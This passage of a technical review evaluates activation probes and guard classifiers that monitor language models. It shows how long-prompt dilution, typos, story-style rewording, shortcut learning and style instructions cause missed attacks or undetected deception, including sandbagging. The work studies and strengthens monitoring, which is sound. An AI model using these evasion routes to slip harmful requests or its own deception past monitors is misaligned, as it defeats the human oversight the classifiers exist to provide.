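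Real traffic would also contain ambiguous messages, which the test left out. GPT-4o rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded messages that scored from 4 to 7 or that GPT-4o labelled with low confidence. Balancing the classes afterwards does not change recall or the false positive rate, but discarding ambiguous messages probably makes both look better than they would be on real traffic. If, hypothetically, 10% of harmless messages were ambiguous and a probe flagged 10% of those but only 1% of the rest, its overall false positive rate would be 1.9%, almost double the 1% rate in a test without ambiguous messages.

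The labels also limit the test. GPT-4o supplied all of them, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people mostly agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. The probes also did worse where people disagreed more.

Training affected the results even when the data stayed the same. The team fine-tuned ordinary language models on the same synthetic messages, and the models' results on the outside datasets varied a lot from one training run to the next. Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better.

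Training on as few as 32 labelled messages from the target setting improved the probes, and with more messages their AUROC exceeded that of the best prompted language model. That comparison favours the probes because the team did not give the language models these extra examples. Even when 256 real messages were available, a probe trained only on those did worse than one trained on the synthetic messages as well.

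But if a danger appears in one message in 100,000, collecting the 16 high-stakes messages among those 32 would take a random sample of about 1.6 million messages.

### A short attack in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattacks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these lost far more performance when the form of the input changed. On prompts of up to about a million tokens, their averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks and their attention probe missed 88%.

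Both failures come from pooling, the step that turns one score per token into one score for the whole prompt. Write *s<sub>j</sub>* for the score of token *j* and *n* for the number of tokens. The three basic choices are:

mean: (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub>

attention: Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub>, where a<sub>j</sub> = exp(q·x<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(q·x<sub>k</sub>)

maximum: max<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub>

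Mean pooling gives every token the weight 1/*n*, so it dilutes a short request in a long prompt. Attention pooling uses a learned vector *q* to give some tokens more weight, but the weights still add up to one, so a million unimportant tokens can together outweigh a few important ones. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens hold 98% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but less than 5% among a million. If harmful tokens score 10 and ordinary ones −1, the prompt's score falls from about 9.8 to about −0.5, and a classifier with a threshold at zero would miss the harmful request.

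Using the highest token score as the score for the whole prompt keeps a high score from being diluted in a long prompt, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of triggering the classifier. A harmless prompt of a million tokens has about a 63% chance.

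Kramár and colleagues' results show both problems. The table also includes Gemini models prompted to classify the text. Each probe has its own threshold, chosen on separate data.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention pooling | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe trained with attention, used with maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
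| Probe, best short window (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Probe, attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The probe that the team selected for further work takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A short attack can fill a window, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute it, and a single odd token among ten is less likely to raise a false alarm. An older design takes the maximum of a running average in which each new token counts for half. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

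Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the window probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. The window probe got most of the benefit while training only on short prompts.

Attention pooling can fail on short texts too, if it puts its weight on the wrong words. McKenzie and colleagues give an example where their attention probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes but put more weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the message low-stakes. They also found that placing a request to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary could lower the score.

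### What one weighted average leaves out

Kramár and colleagues report a weighted test error of 2.64% for the selected probe, but the same probe missed 42.46% of the attacks that a language model had reworded as stories. The weighted error can be so much lower because it averages nine error rates, only one of which comes from the reworded attacks.

The stated weights are 50 for each of the two false positive rates on ordinary traffic, 5 for each of the five miss rates, and 2 for each of the two false positive rates on harmless security questions. They add up to 129, so ordinary traffic accounts for 78% of the total weight and reworded attacks for about 4%.

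These weights do not reproduce the published errors. For the selected probe, they give 4.24% instead of 2.64%. Weighting the miss rates by 2 instead of 5 matches every classifier's published error to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The difference can change which classifier looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower published error than a version of the window probe that uses the maximum (2.21% versus 2.50%), but under the stated weights the probe has the lower error (about 3.6% versus 4.1%).

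With the weights that fit, missing every reworded attack would raise a probe's weighted error only from 2.64% to about 3.65%. A rise in the false positive rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 3% would have the same effect. The weighted error is reasonable for choosing a threshold that users can tolerate, but it is a poor measure of performance on any one kind of attack.

The reworded attacks are a fair test of recall because an automated check confirmed that each story still drew a harmful response from a model. They also took little effort to produce, since a method that revised each story in response to feedback was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to write it once. Language-model classifiers missed many of the stories too, with Gemini 2.5 Flash missing 20.65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 33.87%.

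The selected probe also had difficulty with conversations that turned malicious over several turns, missing 26.25% of them. Its training set included conversations of this kind, but only 41, compared with 1,928 short attacks. The probe missed only 2.41% of the short attacks that the team had altered with known jailbreaks, none of which appeared in its training data. So whether a kind of input appears in the training set does not by itself predict how well a probe will detect it.

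### Typing errors

Typing errors are a much more ordinary change, and people who are upset or in a hurry probably make more of them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who work for the security company Zenity, tested how such errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets and trained the probes on clean text. Then they made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, mostly near its end. The edits included neighbouring-key errors, misplaced capitals and full stops in place of question marks.

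For a probe that used only the activations at the end of the message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed nearly six times as many malicious prompts. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance, because the edits lowered the scores of malicious prompts more than they raised those of harmless ones.

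A typo rotates the activation vector at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, which is more than the roughly 35° between the vectors at the end of two unrelated prompts. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the disturbance remains. A typo therefore has little effect on a probe at the end of a message unless the typo is in the last few words.

These edits barely affected probes that use the whole message. David and colleagues also ran a harsher test, with a typo in every second word. The table gives the loss in recall at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points.

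| Probe | A few edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message protected best against a few errors but worst against many. One bad token hardly moves an average, but when half the words contain typos, the average includes all of them. Attention and the maximum can still use the words that remain intact. A larger network at the last token made no difference, so the weakness of the last-token probe comes from where it takes its activations rather than from its simplicity.

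David and colleagues found two ways to repair the last-token probe. Adding typos to the training data raised its recall on the edited prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. It worked better to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and take the activations from the end of that text, where a typo in the message has little effect. A probe retrained this way caught 98.7% of the edited prompts and 99.3% of the clean ones.

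These results assume that the typos leave the user's meaning intact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that models understood the edited prompt as the same request in 94.6% of cases. The typos sometimes weakened the model's own refusals as well as the probe. In 15 of 294 comparisons with harmful prompts, mostly those with a typo in every second word, a model refused the clean version but complied with the misspelled one.

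Deliberate misspellings may reduce accuracy more. In an earlier experiment that David and colleagues cite, altering only the harmful keywords in each prompt lowered the accuracy of probes on four models from about 95% to about 80%.

### Other languages

A probe trained in one language can work as well in another if the monitored model represents the same meaning in a similar way in both. McKenzie and colleagues found signs of this using synthetic messages in English, French, German and Hindi. A probe trained on some of these languages did about as well on the others. But GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the test included no language with little written text. A probe can only use the information about a message that the monitored model represents, so its performance probably depends on how well that model handles the language.

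Young tested guard models only on English prompts, but his review of earlier studies reports that they consistently do worse in other languages. A shortage of labelled examples in those languages may be one reason. Even measuring the loss is difficult for a language with few speakers, because the people who label the test set must know both the language and the safety policy.

### What separates mild losses from severe ones

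How unusual an input looks is a poor predictor of how much a classifier's performance will drop. A typo can shift a token's activations by more than the difference between two unrelated prompts, yet it lowers the recall of a probe that uses the whole message by only half a percentage point. The same probe misses four in ten cyberattacks rewritten as fluent stories, even though nothing in the text looks unusual.

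Some severe losses occur even though the classifier still detects the harmful content. The attacks in the long prompts used the same kind of words as those in the short ones, and individual tokens still scored high, but pooling produced a low overall score. This is why the ten-token window worked without new training examples, and why moving the last-token probe to a slightly later position reversed most of the loss caused by typos. A developer can easily test for this kind of failure by padding known attacks with harmless text and checking whether the score drops.

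Losses that remain after a change of design are harder to fix. The attention probe, the window probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 43%, 42% and 36% of the stories, respectively. The individual words in a story may no longer look dangerous, and the classifier has to work out what someone could do with the answer. The same is true of the better examples among Young's business and research questions. Large language models did somewhat better on the stories, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed a third of them, so general knowledge is not enough either. New sources of data can also cause this kind of loss. In David and colleagues' tests, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training, even without added typos.

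More training examples are the natural remedy for those losses, but only if the classifier is meant to catch the inputs labeled dangerous in the test. More examples of phishing emails would not help an injection detector that is supposed to ignore them, and a guard model that learned to flag sad stories about refunds would be worse at its job. The simplest way to find out whether a classifier needs more examples or was tested against a different definition of danger is to read a sample of the inputs it missed. Young's new set has only 135 harmful prompts, so someone could read every miss in an afternoon.

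## What do classifiers learn in place of the harm itself?

A classifier can score almost perfectly on held-out examples without learning what makes a message dangerous, by relying on a feature that correlates with danger in its training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A classifier that relies on one misjudges dangerous messages that lack the feature and harmless messages that have it.

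### Several rules that fit the same data

Suppose a classifier is trained only on messages like the first two in this invented table, then receives messages like the other two.

| Message | Begins with "How do I" | Dangerous | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I build a pipe bomb?" | yes | yes | training and use |
| "Summarise this article." | no | no | training and use |
| "How do I bake bread?" | yes | no | use only |
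| "List the parts of a pipe bomb." | no | yes | use only |

Suppose the dangerous messages in a classifier's training data all begin with "How do I" and ask for help with a weapon, while the safe messages do neither. The classifier could fit this data by flagging every message that begins with "How do I" or by flagging every request for help with a weapon. Both rules would also get everything right on a held-out test set from the same source, because phrasing and danger coincide there too. In use, however, the phrasing rule would flag "How do I bake bread?" and pass a request for bomb parts that is worded differently. This situation is called underspecification, because the data leave open which rule the classifier learns.

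Training still settles on one rule, and in a linear probe a little algebra shows which. Let *d* be +1 for a dangerous message and −1 for a harmless one, and let *p* be +1 if the message begins with "How do I" and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activations represent phrasing three times as strongly as danger, so that the probe computes

score = w<sub>1</sub>·3p + w<sub>2</sub>·d

and flags the message if the score is positive. In the training data *p* always equals *d*, so the score is (3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)d, and all weights with the same value of 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> fit equally well. Developers usually add a penalty on w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² to keep the weights small. If 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is 1, the penalty is lowest at w<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.1. Phrasing then contributes 0.9 to the score and danger only 0.1. The bread question scores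 0.8 and the request for bomb parts scores −0.8, so the probe gets both wrong, even though it did learn something about danger.

Adding more training messages of the first two types would not change this, but adding some of the other two would, because the probe can classify all four types correctly only if w<sub>2</sub> is larger than 3w<sub>1</sub>. Qwen Team's training data uses the same approach by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake".

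### Near-perfect accuracy that did not carry over

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts learn shortcuts of this kind. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations came from seven models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmless and one malicious.

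The team then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, plus one of two malicious datasets, and tested them on three unseen datasets. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is one minus the false positive rate. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall. The table gives the share of prompts the probes flagged, as a range across the seven models.

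| Malicious training set | Dolly (false positives) | HarmBench (recall) | AdvBench (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a drop in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but their own figures show drops of 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the two harmful datasets. Larger models did not solve the problem. With BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 17% of AdvBench, while the one on the 8-billion version caught 42%.

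### How much of the drop comes from the test

Measuring recall at a fixed threshold can exaggerate how much worse a classifier is at separating harmful from harmless prompts on new data. If every prompt in a new dataset scores lower than the training prompts did, recall may fall sharply even though harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. AUROC would show this, but calculating it requires both harmful and harmless prompts, and each of these test sets has only one kind.

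The effect can be large. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and set a threshold that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely sound harmful, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. The probes still ranked the OR-Bench prompts better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84.

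The threshold doesn't explain all of Wang and colleagues' results, though. Dolly can serve as the missing harmless class, and in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so about a tenth of the harmless prompts scored higher than every harmful one. Its recall on HarmBench is therefore zero at any false positive rate below 10%.

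Narrow training data probably matter more. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on many datasets, each time leaving out the one used for testing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench at a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues' better probe on the same model caught 41.7% and 29.0%. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different kinds of classifier.

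David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided relying on a fixed threshold by ranking the prompts in each harmful dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts. A similar probe had an AUROC of 0.983 on AdvBench and 0.809 on HarmBench. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 77.7% of AdvBench but 24.2% of HarmBench. Broader training thus seems to remove most of the collapse on AdvBench, but HarmBench remains difficult even with a new threshold.

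### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to find out what their probes rely on. In one, they trained naive Bayes classifiers using only the counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training data, and most exceeded 95%. Wording alone nearly separates the datasets, so a probe could succeed by detecting wording, although this result does not prove that the probes do so.

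A more direct experiment removed the harm and kept the phrasing. GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts so that, for example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then changed the phrasing of the harmless prompts too, the probes flagged at most 17% of them in the two datasets with published results. These results are consistent with the probes relying more on phrasing than on content.

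Two details of the design may make the effect look stronger than it is. First, most of the harmless rewrites seem to have had a near copy in the training data. The HarmBench percentages fit a test on all 200 of its prompts, and a figure such as 24.5% is impossible on the 40 or so that the team would have held out. A probe trained to label "How to make a bomb" as malicious may therefore have been tested on a sentence that differs from it by one word. Second, the rewording step lacks a control, because GPT-4o reworded only the harmless versions. These probes classify most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so they might do the same with reworded prompts simply because the wording is unfamiliar. Rewording the harmful originals too would test this, because a probe that still flagged them must be detecting more than phrasing.

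Trigger words also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues report false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The failures on unfamiliar data hardly depended on which layer the probe read or whether the model had received instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even probes on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although the model has barely begun to combine the meanings of the words at that point.

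### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in what makes one of them dangerous. "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" have the same phrasing and alarming verb. A classifier that uses only those two features must give both questions the same score, so it gets exactly one of them right, and its accuracy on a test set of such pairs is 50%, however well it does on other inputs. Testers can also compare scores without choosing a threshold, by counting how often the dangerous member of a pair scores higher.

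Tsatsos trained and tested probes on XSTest, whose prompts come in groups that share the same kind of alarming words, and held out one group at a time for testing. The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 across four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. A probe can therefore learn more than vocabulary when its training data separate vocabulary from danger.

That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 and the weakest probe 0.67. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were still responding partly to how alarming a prompt sounds. Some of these may not be false alarms, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

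*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) built minimal pairs of images, starting with images that violate a written policy, each with an explanation of why. A language model turned the explanation into a short editing instruction, and an image editor made the change, such as removing a weapon. A vision-language model then answered about five yes-or-no questions to check that the right details had changed and the others had not. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest. The final set has 1,510 pairs.

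Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models the policy and one image at a time. The models classified 58% to 73% of the paired images correctly, compared with 63% to 75% of images from LlavaGuard, the dataset that supplied the unsafe originals. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points, somewhat less than the roughly 5 points the researchers describe, and the models already had trouble with the ordinary LlavaGuard images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, from 68.1% to 63.1%. The most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe. Curves covering all thresholds also showed that the paired images were generally harder.

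Not all of these errors come from shortcuts. One of the models, LLaVA 1.5, uses a separate component to turn each image into numbers, and it made more errors on pairs whose numbers were nearly the same. If a model's activations barely differ between two images, a classifier that reads them has little information for telling the images apart, whatever labels it was trained on. A failed pair therefore shows that the classifier missed the relevant difference, but further tests are needed to determine whether the model missed it too. Helbling and colleagues report that training on pairs also lets small guard models learn from fewer examples.

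### Deception probes and changes of style

Activation probes meant to detect lying can depend on style in the same way. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told four sizes of Gemma 3 to answer 1,000 factual questions either honestly or with a deliberate falsehood. Probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

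To fix this, he added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen styles.

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No style training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| No style training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Trained on four other styles, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

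Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility. But the like-for-like gain from the added styles is only about 0.06, because the probes without style training did far better in the second experiment than in the first. For the larger model, he switched layers between the experiments, which may account for most of its recovery. He mentions no such change for the smaller model. The added styles are still worthwhile, since they remove about three quarters of the remaining ranking errors.

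In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked this, the probe detected these examples as easily as real falsehoods, so it may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Adding styles cannot teach a probe to ignore the instruction, because every deceptive example contains it, whatever the style.

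Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's belief, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

### Does the model represent the danger?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The opposing reading is that the monitored model represents danger well, but the probe's training data don't distinguish it from those patterns. If so, better data or a better way of reading the activations should help.

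Some of Wang and colleagues' results favour the opposing reading. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Gemma 3 4B identified 98.5% of HarmBench prompts as malicious when asked, while the better of its two probes detected 29.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because asking the question changes what the model computes. Without the question, the activations may not yet contain a judgement about whether the prompt is malicious.

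David and Fomin appended a short instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign, then probed the activations at the end of the instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.809 to 0.911 and recall at a 1% false positive rate from 24.2% to 44.8%. An instruction with the meaningless labels A and B raised the AUROC almost as much but cut recall to 4.5%, so the meaning of the labels mattered at this strict threshold. Even the best of the three probes missed more than half of the HarmBench messages at that threshold.

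The most direct evidence that a probe can overlook information comes from research on detecting deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using role-played deception, then tested them on other kinds, including dishonest reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). They described each activation vector by its position along 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. An ordinary probe may use every direction in the activations, but they restricted the probe to a few chosen directions (a subspace) and fitted its weights only on the role-play data.

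| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The figures are AUROCs. With about 15 well-chosen components, the role-play probe performed almost as well as one trained on the test dataset, so the activations contained the information and the role-play labels were good enough for learning how to weight it. The ordinary probe gave the most weight to other components, and restricting a probe to those gave no improvement.

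Finding the right components is the hard part, because the best choice used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which developers lack for rare dangers. The language model worked without those labels. It read the training examples at the two ends of each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would generalise. Its choices closed 78% of the gap to the best choice for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. All the results come from one model and one training dataset.

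Deleting suspected shortcuts has worked less well. Fomin split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into more interpretable features and examined the 50 that his classifier weighted most heavily. He counted 14 as shortcuts because they lost much of their weight when he left out a particular dataset. Such features can also identify which dataset a prompt came from. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the loss on unfamiliar datasets.

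The opposing reading therefore looks right for blunt requests like those in AdvBench, which the models classify as harmful when asked and which probes mostly catch after broader training. It is less certain for disguised requests. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third of the cyberattacks rewritten as stories, so the model may not represent the danger in those clearly enough for any probe to detect.

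## When does mixing training sources help?

Developers usually prepare a classifier for unfamiliar inputs by adding training data from another source, such as a public dataset, labelled traffic or a second generator of synthetic messages. The new source helps if it contains kinds of input the existing data lack, or if it breaks a shortcut that works in the existing data. Some sources do neither, and a badly matched one can create a shortcut that no single source contained.

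### What training on a mixture minimises

Let L<sub>i</sub>(θ) be the average loss on source *i* for a classifier with parameters θ. Training on the pooled data minimises a weighted sum:

L(θ) = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>(θ)

The weight α<sub>i</sub> is the source's share of the pooled examples, unless the developer sets it by hand.

Adding a source with new kinds of input makes the training loss count errors that the other sources don't measure. This is why training on long prompts helped Google DeepMind's attention probe catch long attacks.

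Adding a source can also help when a shortcut that works on the existing data fails on the new source. Suppose that in source A every dangerous message begins with "How do I" and no harmless one does, while in source B half of the dangerous messages and half of the harmless ones begin that way. A classifier that uses only this phrasing makes no errors on A and gets half of B wrong, so its error rate on the mixture is α<sub>B</sub>/2, where α<sub>B</sub> is B's share of the data. If B supplies half the data, the shortcut has a 25% error rate, and training will push the classifier toward a better rule. If B supplies 2%, the error rate is only 1%, and the classifier may well keep using the shortcut.

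Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the weighted sum with the loss on the worst source:

minimise over θ: max<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub>(θ)

Suppose 95% of the training data is ordinary chat and 5% is messages from people in crisis. One classifier has a loss of 0.05 on chat and 0.60 on crisis messages, and another has 0.10 and 0.20. Their average losses, weighted by each group's share of the data, are about 0.08 and 0.11, so ordinary training selects the first classifier. Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is 0.20 instead of 0.60.

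If the sources' shares change to β<sub>i</sub> in deployment, the average loss Σ β<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub> still cannot exceed the worst L<sub>i</sub>. Group DRO therefore protects against subpopulation shift among known sources, but gives no guarantee about kinds of input that no source contains. It also works badly if one source has unreliable labels, because the loss on that source stays high however the classifier is trained, and training gives the other sources too little weight. A large network may fit every training example, and then all the losses are close to zero and the two objectives barely differ.

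### How far one kind of data covers another

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how well one kind of training data substitutes for another. Each probe read the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B to detect one of three things: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The 14 test distributions contained 6,462 conversations in total. Four distributions tested for high-stakes situations and came from McKenzie and colleagues. Another four tested for harmful replies, and in three of these, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe can't use the topic to tell which reply is harmful. The remaining six tested for instruction following, and each covers one way to fail, such as refusing a harmless question or answering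 from an outdated document.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. In the main experiment, their prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test, one kind per test distribution. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations and fitted a curve to the results:

AUROC(*n*) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)<sup>−k</sup>)

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and *k* is its steepness. The probe has made half of its total gain at *n* = *m*, so *m* is called the half-gain size. The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

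Instruction following might need more data simply because it has six kinds of conversation and the others have four. To check, Checkervarty trained probes for each test distribution on conversations of its own kind only, on the whole set, and on the whole set minus its own kind. Three measures summarise the results:

- R is the half-gain size for the whole set divided by the half-gain size for the distribution's own kind. If the kinds substitute perfectly, R is 1. If they teach each other nothing and are equally common, R equals the number of kinds, because only one conversation in four or six is useful.
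- G is the gain in AUROC without the distribution's own kind, as a share of the gain with the whole set.
- T, the transfer AUROC, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same collection.

Checkervarty repeated the tests on real data, meaning development sets from the same sources as the test distributions. Some of that text is synthetic, but the four generators did not write it. The values in the table are medians, so R is not exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

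| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, all kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | generated | 6.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situations | real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | generated | 7.2 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | real | 8.9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
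| Instruction following | real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Probes for every concept need about the same small number of examples to learn a single kind of conversation, but they differ in how much they gain from training on other kinds. A probe for high-stakes situations keeps 95% of its gain when the training set contains nothing like the test distribution, while a probe for instruction following keeps only half to two thirds. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data, to this poor transfer.

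The transfer figures for generated data overestimate how well the probes work on outside data. When Checkervarty scored the same probes on the outside test distributions, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction following. This is probably because conversations from one generator share a style even when they differ in kind. The three concepts stayed in the same order, so a developer could still use T to decide which concept needs data of every kind.

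Checkervarty also gives a rule for estimating R from T and the number of kinds K:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction following on real data, with K = 6 and T = 0.59, the rule gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. On generated data, it gives 3.0, compared with a measured 5.3. Its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured values for 12 of 14 distributions on real data and 8 of 13 on generated data. The rule did not predict which distributions within a concept would need the most data.

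Training on the pooled output of several language models improved the probes for high-stakes situations, made no difference to those for harmful replies, and made those for instruction following worse.

### What the coverage test leaves open

The results suggest that training on 80 synthetic conversations is nearly enough for some concepts, but Checkervarty also used development data from the same sources as the test distributions to decide when to stop training each probe. Those development sets held between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations per concept, which a developer would not have for a rare danger. In the runs on real data, the stopping point depended on a generated set that covered every kind of conversation, including kinds missing from a probe's training data.

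All the test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the only measure was AUROC. Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC for high-stakes situations by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on the generator. In the experiments on typing errors, an even smaller drop in AUROC came with a 12-point loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate, so it is unknown whether 80 conversations are enough at a strict threshold.

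The test sets for high-stakes situations also lack ambiguous cases, and borderline situations might transfer less well than clear ones.

### Data that the monitored model did not write

Synthetic conversations usually contain replies from another language model, which researchers call off-policy data. For dangerous replies, developers often have no alternative. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly between behaviours and is greatest for those that depend on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. They also concluded that probes may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain.

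Checkervarty considers instruction following the closest of the three concepts to intent-based behaviours, and the generation method mattered most for this concept. Describing the test conversations in the generator's prompt raised AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. For harmful replies, the same change added at most 0.03.

### Borrowing examples for a new safety rule

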